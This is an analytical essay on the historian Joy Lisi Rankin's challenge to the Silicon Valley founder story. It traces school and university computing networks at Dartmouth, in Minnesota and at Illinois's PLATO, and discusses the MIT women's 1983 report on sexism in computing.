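# Joy Lisi Rankin's critique of the Silicon Valley founder story in computing history

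## Rankin's work and the founder story she disputes

Joy Lisi Rankin is an American historian of computing. She argues that the usual history of personal computers and online life credits far too few people, namely a handful of male entrepreneurs and the companies they started, mostly in California. She says that in the 1960s and 1970s, students and teachers were already doing much of what those men get credit for, on shared, partly publicly funded networks. She made the case at length in *A People's History of Computing in the United States* (Harvard University Press, 2018). She calls the usual account the "Silicon Valley mythology"; a more neutral name is the founder story.

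Rankin came to history through educational technology. She double-majored in mathematics and history at Dartmouth College, then spent about ten years launching educational programmes, including an online site for learners of English and online courses for rural students. In Lady Science's *Not the Silicon Valley Mythology*, a podcast interview from October 2018, she recalled that students and teachers never used the technology quite as they were supposed to, and that what they did instead was more interesting. Later, while reading for her doctoral exams, she found histories of computing full of businesses and the military. In Overdue Conversations' *Joy Lisi Rankin Transcript* (2021), she remembered thinking, "Where are we, and where are my students and my educators?" A passing paragraph about Dartmouth's computer system in the 1960s gave her a place to look for them.

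Rankin is a Dartmouth graduate writing about Dartmouth, and a former educational technologist who finds that classrooms mattered. Both facts are relevant to judging her work, but neither makes her wrong, and she strongly criticizes Dartmouth's macho computing culture.

She finished her doctorate at Yale in 2015. Around the time the book came out, she was at Michigan State University and was a contributing editor of Lady Science, a magazine about women and gender in science, according to her profile on Women Also Know History, a directory of historians. She then led the research programme on gender, race and power in AI at New York University's AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of artificial intelligence. Her present post is unclear. In *Computing Then And Now with Joy Lisi Rankin* (2025), recorded in April 2024, the hosts of Computing Up call her "an author, historian,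 and academic" and name no employer. Her second book, *Most Intelligent*, on AI, the tech industry and meritocracy, was still in progress when she gave the talk announced in Brown University's *The Critical Computing Speaker Series presents Joy Lisi Rankin*, and it does not seem to have appeared since.

### From punched cards to personal computers

Around 1960, a computer was usually a mainframe, big enough to fill an office and far too expensive for a person to own. Rankin counts about six thousand computer installations in the United States in the early 1960s, mostly in military, business and research settings. In 1962, General Electric priced one of its average mainframes, with auxiliary equipment, at nearly $240,000, or close to $2 million in 2018 money. Owners didn't want such expensive machines to sit idle, so operators grouped programs and ran one group after another, a method called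 batch processing.

Batch processing kept the computer busy but made its users wait. Rankin's first chapter opens with Thomas Kurtz, a Dartmouth mathematician, traveling to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) one Tuesday in 1958 with a steel box of punched cards. The holes in each card stood for letters, numbers and symbols, and a stack of cards in the right order made up a program. Kurtz took the 6:20 train to Boston, handed his cards to an employee at MIT's computer center, and waited several hours. He collected the printouts late in the afternoon and saw on the train home that his program had produced errors again. A misplaced period could be enough to spoil a run, and he would not get another try for two weeks.

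Time-sharing, which engineers developed in the early 1960s, let many people use one mainframe at once. Each user sat at a terminal connected by telephone line to the mainframe, which could be in another state. The terminal was often a teletypewriter, a keyboard with a built-in printer that printed both what the user typed and what the computer sent back. The computer worked briefly on one person's program, paused to check for other requests, worked briefly on those, and then returned to the first. Because people type and think slowly compared with a processor, the machine could serve ten or twenty users, or even a hundred, and each could write and run programs as if alone. Users didn't book slots on the machine; as Rankin explained to Overdue Conversations, the "time" in the name is the computer's own, which it divides among its users.

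Time-sharing let someone with a faulty program fix it in minutes and try again. Because every terminal connected to the same mainframe, the terminals also formed a network, over which a student in rural Maine could type messages to a student in Connecticut without paying for a long-distance call. Rankin thinks Kurtz made the best comparison. He likened time-sharing to a library with open stacks, where readers browse and take down books themselves, and batch processing to one where they hand a slip to a clerk and hope to get the book they want.

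The personal computer dealt with scarcity by giving each user a processor instead of having many users share one. Engineers had learned in the late 1950s to put several transistors on one piece of silicon, the integrated circuit, and in 1971 Intel began to sell a microprocessor, a whole central processor on a chip. As such chips became cheap, people had less reason to share a processor. A machine with its own processor did not need a telephone line to a mainframe, and most early personal computers had no network connection of any kind. Most tellers of the founder story dwell on what buyers gained, a computer of their own, but Rankin asks about the loss of connection to other users.

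### The case for the founders

The best-known tellers of the founder story are two journalists, Steven Levy, in *Hackers* (1984), and Walter Isaacson, in *The Innovators* (2014). One can build a good argument for the story from their material, starting with who owned the computers. On a time-sharing network, a school or a company owned the computer, decided who got an account, and could take the account away. Students usually lost theirs when they graduated.

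In January 1975, MITS, a small firm in New Mexico, began offering the Altair 8800, a computer built around an Intel microprocessor, as a kit for about $400. Buyers owned the machine and soldered it together themselves. It had switches and lights instead of a keyboard and screen, and it could do almost nothing useful, but thousands of people ordered it. Some of them met at the Homebrew Computer Club in Silicon Valley to show one another what they had made. Steve Wozniak, who also attended, designed the Apple II, which Apple sold from 1977 fully assembled, with a keyboard and colour graphics. After the packaged spreadsheet program VisiCalc came out in 1979, a shopkeeper could use a computer for real work without writing code. That was a real change from networks like Dartmouth's, whose great achievement was teaching people to program.

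Cheap chips alone do not explain this, because large companies could buy the same chips. Hewlett-Packard, where Wozniak worked, turned his design down. Investors were also wary of software. Larry Ellison, a co-founder of the database company Oracle, has said that venture capitalists rejected him and then checked his briefcase for a stolen copy of Businessweek. Leslie Berlin, a historian at Stanford's Silicon Valley Archives, repeats that story in the World Economic Forum's *The unknown history of Silicon Valley*, an interview about *Troublemakers*, her book on the valley's lesser-known innovators. One of them is Mike Markkula, who owned a third of Apple, as Jobs and Wozniak each did. He made Apple the youngest company to reach the Fortune 500, at a time when dozens of small firms were trying to build personal computers. With so many firms trying, somebody would probably have sold a personal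 computer without Steve Jobs, but building a company that lasted seems to have been the hard part.

In his biography of Jobs, Isaacson quotes him on the founder's role: "People don't know what they want until you show it to them." On this view, the public wasn't waiting for a personal computer, so someone had to make one first, at their own risk, to find out whether people wanted it.

Neither Levy nor Isaacson tells the crude version of the founder story, in which a lone genius does everything. Levy begins with students at MIT in the late 1950s, long before Apple, and admires their belief in open access and shared code. Isaacson emphasizes teamwork. The historians Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley credit him for this in *Innovators Assemble*, published in Communications of the ACM, but they find his book a fairly conservative retelling, concerned more with the invention of technologies than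 with their sale or use. They say his "geek revolutionaries" are mostly entrepreneurs rather than academics.

Isaacson agrees that Jobs had help, so pointing this out does not answer him. The issue is who belongs on the team, and his is made up of inventors and company builders. He adds women to it, including the programmers of ENIAC, an electronic computer that the US Army paid for during the Second World War. Haigh and Priestley reply that more than fifty women worked on ENIAC in 1944 alone, that many of the women on the project wired and soldered it, and that their names survive only in accounting records and personnel forms. Adding the programmers still leaves a history about heroes. Another column in Communications of the ACM suggests that the reason for this focus on heroes may be commercial, since trade publishers seem to have decided, perhaps correctly, that computing history sells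 only when it is full of people readers already know.

Margaret O'Mara, a historian of Silicon Valley, takes a position between the founder story and Rankin's critique. She accepts that there are "genius individuals who do extraordinary things", but argues in OneZero's *The Hidden History of How the Government Kick-Started Silicon Valley* that public spending and public education made their breakthroughs possible. Her best example is the integrated circuit, which Robert Noyce and others developed at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early Silicon Valley company. The chip had no commercial market at first. Then NASA, the American space agency, ordered large numbers for the Apollo moon programme, which drove the price down until Fairchild could sell the chip as an ordinary product. O'Mara says federal money launched a computer industry that no official in Washington had planned.

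This strongly corrects the idea that founders did it alone, but it still treats them as central. The government in O'Mara's example is a customer, and the company still makes the product that matters. In *Core memory weavers and Navajo women made the Apollo missions possible*, a February 2022 essay in Science News, Rankin turns to the people who assembled the same chips, mostly Navajo women at a plant that Fairchild opened in Shiprock, New Mexico, in 1965. Rankin's account of who made the chips and O'Mara's account of who paid for them can both be right, and the two agree on the role of public money.

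### What Rankin objects to

Rankin disputes the Silicon Valley founder story. Audrey Watters, a writer on educational technology, quotes her summary of it on Teaching Machines. The story begins with remote, room-sized mainframes that belonged to IBM and the military-industrial complex. Then, around 1975, young men tinkering in their garages near San Francisco built personal computers and set everyone free. A longer version continues through Apple and Microsoft to Google and Facebook, and credits Americans' digital culture to what Rankin calls "a few guys, or a few corporations".

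Rankin accepts part of the founder story. Her first chapter describes the computers of the early 1960s as remote, inaccessible and unfamiliar to most Americans, and she does not deny that Apple sold a great many computers. She disputes the story's account of the ten years or so before 1975, in which nothing happens to ordinary people. If students were writing programs, playing games and sending one another messages in those years, then personal and social computing existed before the men in the garages began selling a particular kind of machine for it.

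Rankin uses "founding fathers" to mean the men at the origin of the Silicon Valley story. In the Lady Science interview she lists the homebrew hobbyists, Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Jeff Bezos. The phrase echoes the way Americans talk about the creation of their country, and "fathers" is deliberate. She objects both to how few men the story includes and to the lesson readers take from that, that "only a few people can create change". She thinks people get their sense of what is possible from stories about where they came from, so a history that credits only a few men leaves everyone else waiting for another one to create change.

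As a claim about psychology, this is a conviction for which Rankin offers no evidence in the interview. It works better as a claim about precedent. People in the 1960s seriously discussed computing as a utility, like water or electricity, and some schools had something close to it. Someone who knows this history can cite it when arguing for a publicly funded network for everyone, an idea that will seem odd or utopian to someone who believes that personal computing began as a product. Rankin thinks a utility could have led to a terminal in every home, connected from the start, but she says historians are reluctant to project, and she does not think such a network would have spared anyone harassment or racism.

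When Lina Moe, the host of Overdue Conversations, read Rankin a passage that included Jobs's remark about people not knowing what they want, Rankin noted that he was talking about customers. For two decades, many Americans had used computers without buying anything, because a school district or the federal government had paid. Rankin said Jobs was such a good salesman that he "sold people on forgetting" this. That is an overstatement, because most adults in 1977 had never used a terminal and had nothing to forget. But she is right that a person can want a computer, and use one well, before any company shows them a product.

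In the book, Rankin proposes a remedy: "We need histories not of computers, but of the act of computing." A history of computers is about objects, which have inventors, launch dates and manufacturers, so founders appear in it almost automatically. A history of computing has to include the people who did it. This also changes the starting date. A historian who counts machines sold to individuals can sensibly begin in 1975, but one who counts people with no technical training writing and running their own programs has to begin at Dartmouth in 1964.

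Rankin disliked the word "users" because it suggests people who take what they are given. She tried "authors" and "makers" before settling on "computing citizens", meaning people who take part in a shared computing community. Computing consumers, by contrast, buy a machine and use it by themselves.

She also used this method to choose which papers to ask for. Other historians had written about Dartmouth from the files of Kurtz and his colleague John Kemeny. When the archivists offered her those files, she declined and asked for the computer center's records and any newsletters. In Minnesota she had already found one very slim folder of newsletters from a group of school districts that shared a computer, and she built a chapter on it. At the University of Illinois, the administrators of a teaching network called PLATO had deleted users' public messages every two weeks to free memory, after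 printing them.

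## Her evidence from Dartmouth, Minnesota and Illinois

### Dartmouth and BASIC

In 1961 or 1962 Thomas Kurtz, who had been carrying punched cards to MIT by train, proposed to John Kemeny that Dartmouth use time-sharing to give every student free access to a computer. Rankin describes the proposal in *Back to BASIC*, a 2019 Dartmouth Alumni Magazine essay adapted from her book. MIT and Carnegie Mellon also had time-sharing in the 1960s, but hardly anyone except scientists and engineers used it there. Dartmouth built its system for undergraduates, and undergraduates led by Michael Busch and John McGeachie programmed it. The system began running in 1964 on General Electric computers, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency, helped pay for it.

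Kemeny and Kurtz also wrote a new language for it, the Beginner's All-purpose Symbolic Instruction Code, or BASIC, whose commands were mostly ordinary words such as PRINT. Rankin says people could learn it in minutes and master it in hours. She compares two ski programs from 1967. A senior at Williams College spent 50 hours writing one in FORTRAN, a language popular with scientists and engineers, while a Vermont ski instructor spent 10 hours writing a similar one in BASIC. Two programs are thin evidence of how much faster BASIC was, but it is striking that a ski instructor was programming at all.

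Kemeny and Kurtz put programming into first-year mathematics, and the class of 1968 was the first required to learn BASIC. *Computers Were Supposed to Be Good*, The Nation's review of Rankin's book, reports that about 80 percent of students and 40 percent of the faculty came to use the system. The student figure partly reflects the requirement. But the trade magazine Datamation (1971) reported that more than 100 undergraduate courses made significant use of computing by early 1971, and students kept returning to the system when no course required it.

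People often used the Dartmouth network to play games. Kemeny, a football fan, wrote a football game after Dartmouth won a trophy in 1965 as the best team in the East. Staff at the computer center later added a multiplayer version, so that students at teletypes on campus and across New England could play together. One member of the class of 1968 flirted over the network with a Mount Holyoke student whom he later married. Rankin regards these uses as personal and social computing by people who did not own computers.

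Between 1967 and 1970 a formal project also connected 18 public and private high schools from Connecticut to Maine to Dartmouth's network, including schools in farming towns and elite boarding schools. Dartmouth charged them nothing for computer time, but they had to find a teletype and pay the telephone bill. Students used the terminals for up to 12 hours a day, and some boys at Phillips Exeter Academy got up at 4 a.m. for a turn. Students wrote programs that composed haiku, prepared tax returns and scored sailboat races. Julia Hawthorne, a 13-year-old in Hanover, Dartmouth's home town, wrote a checkers game. By Dartmouth College's count, the network at its peak served 30 colleges and 20 secondary schools in New England, and 12 more colleges in Canada.

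BASIC spread further than the network did. Digital Equipment Corporation put the language on its minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes, and published teaching materials to go with it. Rankin says Apple copied this approach a decade later.

### Minnesota's school network

The link between New Hampshire and Minneapolis began at University High School, a laboratory school of the University of Minnesota, where a group of mathematics teachers decided in 1963 that every child needed access to a computer. One of them, Dale LaFrenz, who later ran the Minnesota Educational Computing Consortium (MECC), told the story to Judy O'Neill in *An Interview with Dale Eugene Lafrenz, MECC CEO* (1995), an oral history for the Charles Babbage Institute. At first, students took pre-punched cards from a box, wrapped their data around them with a rubber band, and mailed the bundle to Control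 Data, a local computer maker. The results came back a week later, and about 70 percent of the time they contained an error.

Then Bob Albrecht, a graduate student who had worked at Control Data, told the teachers about time-sharing and BASIC. (Albrecht later promoted BASIC in California through his newspaper, The People's Computer Company.) The teachers telephoned Kemeny, who said they could use Dartmouth's computer free if they could pay for the call. The General Electric Foundation gave them $5,000, which they spent on one teletype, a device to connect it to a telephone, and long-distance charges. *How Minnesota Teachers Invented a Proto-Internet More Centered on Community Than Commerce* (Rankin, 2019) dates the terminal to the 1965–66 school year. When the grant ran out, the teachers bought time from Pillsbury, the flour company, which ran Dartmouth's software on its own General Electric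 machine.

The teachers then persuaded colleagues elsewhere. In 1967, 18 school districts around Minneapolis and St. Paul used a state law on joint public bodies to set up a shared computing service, Total Information for Educational Systems, or TIES. LaFrenz dated its start to about 1968 and remembered that a federal grant supported it. Students could save programs to the TIES library, where people in other districts could use and change them. In 1972 mathematics teacher Linda Borry led an experiment in computer-composed music, and by 1974 students were playing a network version of the dice game Yahtzee.

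The state created MECC in 1973 to extend this kind of service to all of Minnesota. Rankin grants that officials wanted to control the rising cost of several separate networks, but she stresses fairness, since students near the Twin Cities had far more access than those elsewhere. LaFrenz puts cost first, saying that the governor's office decided computer spending was out of control and refused any increase until each part of government had a statewide plan. The two accounts are compatible, and access did become fairer. Rankin writes that within two years, three times as many students outside the Twin Cities had access.

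MECC's service was poor at first. State purchasing rules led it to choose a Univac mainframe that was $55,000 cheaper than Control Data's, on a contract worth about $7 million. The machine was supposed to serve 435 terminals at once but couldn't. Univac kept 20 people on site for a year to make it work. LaFrenz said users "hated, hated, hated" it until about spring, when it began to work and they started to like it. By then it had failed its formal test, and around 1977 MECC replaced it with Control Data machines.

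Rankin says that in 1974–75 MECC's network had about 800 terminals and served 84 percent of the state's public school students. *MECC*, an article from The Strong, a museum of play, gives a later figure of more than 95 percent. These percentages probably count all students whose schools had a connection, so the share who used it may have been lower. At TIES, which covered more than 130,000 students, about 26,000 logged on during 1970–71, or at most a fifth. Even so, a teacher in a small town could get her class onto a computer, which was almost impossible in most other states.

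### Who made The Oregon Trail?

In late 1971 Don Rawitsch, a history major at Carleton College, was student teaching at Jordan Junior High in Minneapolis. He had sketched a board game about the settlers who went west in wagons in the 1840s. His roommates Bill Heinemann and Paul Dillenberger, who were student teaching mathematics at another school, suggested turning it into a computer game. Greg Toppo interviewed all three for *'Oregon Trail' at 50* (2021). Heinemann wrote the code and Dillenberger debugged it. They had about ten days, and worked on a teletype in a small room off the janitor's closet. The program was about 800 lines long, and Rawitsch's class first played it on 3 December 1971. Rankin's Minnesota essay correctly gives the year as 1971, but her Dartmouth Alumni Magazine essay gives it as 1970.

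The teletype connected to a Hewlett-Packard computer that the Minneapolis schools ran themselves. LaFrenz calls it an HP 2000, while 50 Years of Text Games' *1971* lists an HP 2100. Both can be correct, because the HP 2000 was a time-sharing system built around Hewlett-Packard's 2100-series processors. The language was Time-Shared BASIC, the company's own version of BASIC, according to *On the Trail of the Oregon Trail, Part 3* (2011). The schools had their own machine because outside computer time was expensive. Honeywell charged $1,000 a month per terminal, so a district with many terminals could save money by leasing a computer.

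Rawitsch deleted the game at the end of term but kept a printout. MECC hired him in 1974, and over Thanksgiving he typed the program back in. He then changed how often misfortunes struck to match the diaries of real travellers, according to Philip Bouchard in *The Earliest Versions of the Game*. MECC put the game on its statewide system in 1975 and released an Apple II version in 1980. In 1985 Bouchard led the MECC team that wrote a new game for the Apple II, using none of the 1971 code. Most of what people now remember, including dysentery, tombstones and river crossings, comes from that version.

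The three student teachers gave MECC their game and never earned anything from it. By 1995, The Oregon Trail brought in about a third of MECC's revenue of more than $30 million. MECC first publicly honoured them as the game's creators at an event in the Mall of America. Toppo dates this to 1994, but Minnesota Historical Society's *Oregon Trail (computer game)* gives 1995 and lists a February 1995 newspaper report on the mall launch, so 1995 is more likely.

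A founder story would probably center on Rawitsch, who had the idea for the game and later revived it, or on Apple, whose computer brought it to schools across the country. The Strong gives MECC most of the credit for the game's success and notes that the Apple II version won it a wide audience. Rankin names all three student teachers and places them in a network that included Dartmouth's language, computers that school districts had pooled money to use, and a state body that distributed programs. Of these accounts, hers seems to fit the 1971 game best. Without the school district's computer, Rawitsch would have had a board game for one class, and he says the program would have had no home without MECC. Her account fits the 1985 game less well, since salaried staff designed it for a machine that schools and families had to buy.

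### PLATO in Illinois

PLATO, or Programmed Logic for Automatic Teaching Operations, started out narrower than either of the other networks. Its builders at the University of Illinois, led by Don Bitzer, called it "an automatic teaching device" in the title of a 1961 paper, which appears in Citizens of PLATO's *PLATO Reports and Research*. An early lesson, from 1963, taught nursing students to treat heart attacks in a simulated laboratory.

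Users at Dartmouth and in Minnesota read the computer's output on paper, but users of Illinois's PLATO system had screens. In the 1960s the Illinois group developed the plasma display, a flat panel of tiny gas-filled cells. Each cell stayed lit until the computer turned it off, so the terminal could hold a drawing or a page of text without constantly redrawing it.

The project was expensive. The NSF, the Defense Department and other federal agencies backed it, and the state added more than a million dollars in 1968, according to the University of Illinois. *University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Computer-based Education Research Laboratory*, an archival record from SNAC, summarizes a 1970 deal in which Control Data leased the laboratory a mainframe at a reduced rate and promised royalties on the PLATO systems it sold, in exchange for the right to make and sell the laboratory's inventions.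 After a new mainframe arrived in 1972, up to 1,000 people could use PLATO at once at the university, a nearby community college and local elementary schools.

They took lessons, sent one another messages, posted on public boards and played multiplayer games such as Avatar. In Rankin's view, email, message boards and online communities took shape here. The historian Lara Freidenfelds, reviewing the book in Nursing Clio's *Take Back the Net*, was most impressed by how early people foresaw this. She says Rankin shows that people building networks in the early 1960s already expected them to carry what we now call email, message boards and screen sharing.

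Two graduate students, Stuart Umpleby and Valarie Lamont, tried to use PLATO for politics. Umpleby saw it as a "mass communications system with feedback". According to an essay in the magazine Radical Software, apparently his, a good medium for public debate should let people ask questions and make sure they understand the background before they give an opinion. Neither is possible with a newspaper or a broadcast. A teaching computer already checks whether a student has understood one step before going on to the next, so it can do both.

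Lamont built a working example about Boneyard Creek, a local environmental issue. Residents of Champaign-Urbana sat at a terminal and went through text, slides, maps and graphs, then typed comments or filled in a questionnaire. In *New Directions for the Teaching Computer*, Lamont (1972) reported that they were willing to work through such a program and wanted more of them. They also told her that the terminals were in inconvenient places, that they wanted more information about costs and the views of interest groups, and that the program was somewhat biased. Her participants were civic leaders and interested citizens, not a random sample, so she showed that the idea could work but not that the general public would take it up.

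The government funded PLATO but did not always welcome this use of it. The University of Illinois' *PLATO Gave Us The First Digital Public Forum* (2019), repeating a Slate article, recounts that during Watergate the NSF and the Pentagon each telephoned Bitzer to say that the White House had threatened PLATO's funding over this work. The forum could lose its funding by annoying an official, which is a serious weakness in a public alternative to company platforms, though the threat also suggests that someone in Washington took the experiment seriously.

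### From citizens to consumers

In the 1960s, people had discussed a computing utility that government would regulate for the public good, and Minnesota came close to having one. MECC sold its services at cost to the state's schools and colleges. A 16-member board representing those institutions and the state oversaw it.

In 1978 MECC signed its contract with Apple. Kent Kehrberg, a staff member, had returned from a California conference and said he had seen a small box that did everything the mainframe did, in colour. LaFrenz told him to keep quiet, because MECC had five years of payments left on its new machines. But MECC bought five Apple IIs, then invited bids for a statewide contract. Apple won partly by default. The evaluation committee leaned towards Radio Shack's computer, but the company would not follow the state's bidding procedure, and Atari and Commodore missed the deadline.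 Minnesota schools took more than 500 Apples in the first year.

This contract let schools and other non-profit educational bodies buy Apple IIs at a reduced price, according to MECC's *Microcomputer Report of the Minnesota Educational Computing Consortium* (1982), whose text dates from about 1979. That is more modest than The Nation's description of it as a contract to give students their own computers, and as the moment when a publicly subsidized commons began to turn into a business. Schools had good reasons to buy the machines. Few classrooms had a telephone, calls were expensive, and users often got a busy signal. A programming class of 30 might share one terminal. Many schools also preferred to own and control a computer instead of paying a fee to share one.

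Schools also kept using MECC's mainframe after the Apples arrived. MECC distributed software through it, so a teacher could dial in and download the latest version of a program onto a disk. Apple said in an advertisement that most of the state's Apples communicated with the mainframe. MECC did not shut the time-sharing system down until 1983.

By then MECC was selling software to schools across the country. A 1984 law, the Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota Educational Computing Corporation*, turned it into a state-owned corporation. Minnesota schools would still pay only cost, but legislators wanted MECC to need less of the state's money. The law also made MECC's source code a trade secret, which protected it from disclosure even though the public owned the company. This is the best evidence from Minnesota for Rankin's reading, because in the early 1970s a student could open a program from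 another district and change it.

The 1984 law barred MECC's board from selling the company, so LaFrenz, by then its president, had to ask the legislature to change the law. He said MECC needed capital to write software for Macintosh and Microsoft machines before the Apple II died out, and that the state could not provide it. Legislators asked him why they should fix something that wasn't broken. In 1991 an affiliate of an investment fund, North American Fund II, bought MECC. Education Week's *Technology Column* (1991) reported the price as undisclosed, but the Minnesota Historical Society gives it as $5.25 million. The new owners took MECC public in 1994 by selling 26 percent of it for $22 million, which valued the whole company at about $85 million. In hindsight, Minnesota sold cheaply, but LaFrenz had written to 50 or 60 possible buyers and received six real bids, and Apple and IBM had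 both declined.

Rankin told Lady Science that the people in her book lost something when isolated machines replaced their networks. The loss was real, but schools were not fighting to keep the network. Local officials wanted their own computers and also resented taking direction from MECC on administrative computing. Between 1978 and 1983, Minnesota schools had computers that they owned and could connect to a public network, which was better than either of the arrangements Rankin contrasts. Unfortunately, the state then let the network go.

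Rankin also argues that if other states had followed Minnesota, their students would have been computing citizens too. She may be right, but Minnesota was unusual. LaFrenz remembered that school boards there were likely to include people from Univac, Control Data, Honeywell and 3M, and that the argument was usually over whose computer to use.

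## Gender and exclusion, from Dartmouth to MIT's AI laboratory

Rankin gives schools and colleges the central role that the Silicon Valley story gives to founders, but she does not present them as blameless. Dartmouth did not admit women as undergraduates until 1972, and she thinks the young men who ran its network helped create the macho culture now associated with technology companies. She makes this argument in *Tech-Bro Culture Was Written in the Code* (2018), a Slate essay adapted from her book.

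### Who used Dartmouth's network

Of the first nine schools to connect to Dartmouth, seven were private and all-male. Boys at the private schools could use a teletype for 72 hours a week, while public school students got 40, so the private school boys had 80 percent more time to learn to program. Rankin does not explain the gap. It may simply reflect when the buildings were open, since 40 hours is five eight-hour days, 72 is six twelve-hour days, and boarding students stay at school after classes end.

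The cost of a teletype and telephone calls favored richer schools, though the network widened later. According to Rankin's essay in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, a computer club for Hanover schoolchildren gained several hundred members in 1964–65, and at least one local girl, the 13-year-old who wrote a checkers game, was programming. The typical undergraduate user was an affluent white man, but other people used the terminals too.

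Rankin finds part of the problem in John Kemeny's hopes for computing. He expected Dartmouth men to become leaders in business, government, science and the military, and thought they would need to understand computers. He also believed that computing would become essential to American democracy. Rankin credits him with foresight, but points out that the future leaders he was training were all male and nearly all white.

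The computer center's treatment of race was sometimes crude. In 1962 Dartmouth students gave the name SCALP to a compiler, a program that translates code for the machine. The college's unofficial mascot at the time was "the Indian", and The Nation quotes Rankin's reading of SCALP as a nod to stereotypes of Native American savagery. The center's newsletter also ran well-meaning coverage of A Better Chance (ABC), a program for disadvantaged teenagers, many of them Black. Rankin argues that the coverage mostly drew attention to how these students differed from the white majority.

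In Rankin's account, the football games that people played on the network for fun also show who felt at home there. The network had at least three of these games. The Kiewit Computation Center, which opened in 1966, stood near Fraternity Row, and many men remembered bringing dates there before or after a real football game to show off their programming. This is weak evidence of exclusion, because a football game doesn't keep anyone out and women at Mount Holyoke were using the network too. The student staff's behavior is better evidence. Kemeny and Kurtz had wanted computing to make students equal, but the students created a hierarchy. They mocked beginners who thought the teletype was the computer, and as a practical joke they inserted meaningless text into the output of other people's programs.

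Women worked at Kiewit as programmers, operators, librarians and secretaries. Janet Price, who joined in 1968, was an expert on FORTRAN, lectured on it and wrote programs for the faculty. Ruth Bogart programmed for social scientists. But the newsletter often introduced women through their husbands, while it rarely introduced the men's wives. When its editor, Lois Woodard, left, readers learned that her husband was about to start a marketing program at General Electric. Rankin and other historians depend on such newsletters, and it is easy for them to miss that a woman introduced as somebody's wife was also a programmer.

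The Slate essay does not mention the women who taught in the network schools, although Rankin's work on Minnesota includes Linda Borry, the mathematics teacher who led the computer music experiment. The omission weakens her argument. Rankin says Dartmouth's masculine culture spread through its network, through national policy advice from Kemeny and Kurtz, and above all through BASIC. A programming language does not carry fraternity customs, so her claim about BASIC depends on what happened in the classrooms where children learned it, and a classroom Borry ran may have been nothing like Kiewit.

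### Nineteen women at MIT

Rankin quotes the newsletter on the women of Kiewit, but at MIT she found women who had described their own experience. Her essay "Misogyny and the Making of the Tech Fratriarchy" appeared in *New Histories of Computational Personhood* (2022), a set of journal essays edited by Kris Cohen and Scott Richmond. Its main source is *Barriers to Equality in Academia* (1983), a report by nineteen women who studied or did research in MIT's computer science and AI laboratories.

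The women began meeting weekly in the autumn of 1981, when computer science had 13 women among its 149 graduate students. They compiled a list of incidents, worded to hide who was involved, and gave it to the faculty in April 1982. A revised list went to everyone in the field at MIT in May, and the full report followed in February 1983. According to the MIT report's appendix, all the women who were computer science graduate students in residence in 1981 took part. They asked readers to cite them as a group. The names in the appendix include Jeannette Wing and Deborah Estrin, who both became leading computer scientists.

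Some of the harms the MIT women described were professional. Men treated them as women first and colleagues second, ignored them in meetings, patronized them and doubted their qualifications. One woman's group had a machine that only one person could use at a time, and a male student would often push her, but not the men, away from it. Another woman wanted to do research and was offered a paper to proofread. The women also described a double bind in which a quiet woman might be told she wasn't pushy enough for MIT and a forceful one might be called "Mrs. Attila the Hun".

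Other harms were social. Men took friendliness for romantic interest, so a technical conversation over lunch could end with an invitation to dinner. A colleague put his hand on one woman's breast while they were talking in her office. A professor intermittently followed a first-year student without speaking to her. The women called the constant staring "the fishbowl syndrome". To cope, some deliberately dressed unattractively or chose research topics that needed little contact with other people. Some very capable women left MIT without finishing their degrees.

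### Why "masculine" is too weak a word

Rankin interprets these incidents using the feminist philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny. Manne defines misogyny by what it does to women, so a man can take part in it without hating anyone. She argues that it enforces the rules of a patriarchal society. Under these rules, women owe men certain things, such as care and sexual attention, and must not take things that men regard as their own, such as money, status and public recognition. Rankin applies both rules to the MIT incidents, in which men expected women to give them dates, telephone numbers and computer time, and denied women technical credit, supervision and financial support.

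She then follows one category, obscenity, through the history of computing. The MIT women had complained about a picture of a nude woman that colleagues printed out and sometimes used to demonstrate the system's graphics. By the late 1950s, a screen built for SAGE, an American air defense system, could already display a nearly naked pin-up copied from an Esquire calendar. In 1960 Lawrence Roberts, later called a "father of the internet", used a picture of a Playboy model as the sample image in his MIT master's thesis. Researchers at the University of Southern California scanned a picture of another Playboy model in 1973, and the scan, known as "Lena", became one of the most widely used test images in computing.

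That same year Digital Equipment Corporation, which had put BASIC on its minicomputers, published *101 BASIC Computer Games*. One program in it, BUNNY, prints the Playboy rabbit. Another, UGLY, is a joke about a fat woman. It "draws an ugly woman" from three numbers that the user types in for her bust, waist and hips. These are only two of the 101 programs, but none of the others refers directly to men or women, so a girl looking for someone like herself would have found only these. David Ahl, the book's author, claimed that it was the first computer book to sell a million copies. Rankin has no evidence of how girls reacted to the two programs.

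Other historians had traced how computing became masculine, but Rankin thinks the word "masculine" misses what the MIT women were describing. Football games made Kiewit masculine, but a woman could still have played them, whereas a man who pushes a colleague off a computer is acting directly against her. "Toxic masculinity" isn't much better, because it usually refers to the faults of individual men, and the MIT women were describing how a whole workplace enforced its expectations.

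Rankin calls the result the "tech fratriarchy". She borrows the idea, a social structure in which a brotherhood holds power, from the writer Amanda Montell and makes misogyny part of the definition. The word also suggests college fraternities, which suits her argument that sexist computing took shape partly in university computer centers.

The MIT women, by contrast, wrote in their report's introduction that they were mostly concerned with subtle, often unintentional behavior, and that most people in the department wanted to treat everyone fairly. They also thanked the faculty and administration for their support. Peter Elias, who headed the computer science side of the department, wrote in an appendix that he was "surprised and dismayed" by the extent of the problems, and a group of men began meeting weekly to discuss them. In a few cases, though, harassment got worse after the list came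 out.

None of this refutes Rankin, because good intentions don't matter under Manne's definition. But the definition groups a man who gropes a colleague with one who solves a colleague's research problem without being asked, while the MIT women carefully separated overt discrimination from the subtle kind. Rankin also overstates some incidents. She writes that women were "obligated" to wear two-piece bathing suits at summer technical meetings. The report describes a lesser but still objectionable incident, in which a secretary planning one meeting told one woman that the host would prefer that she wear one.

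Rankin leaves out an episode that would have suited a people's history. The first version of the list included remarks about secretaries, and when the secretaries read it they objected that it demeaned them. The authors agreed, apologized, and removed the remarks. Although they were protesting that their colleagues didn't see them, they had also left out some of the women on the research staff, who were hurt.

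### What Misa's numbers show

Rankin wants to explain how computing *became* hostile to women, but a report from one university in 1983 can't show a change over time. The earliest pin-up she describes dates from the 1950s, which suggests that some of the hostility was there almost from the start. Counting the women in computing is a cruder measure, but it shows a trend.

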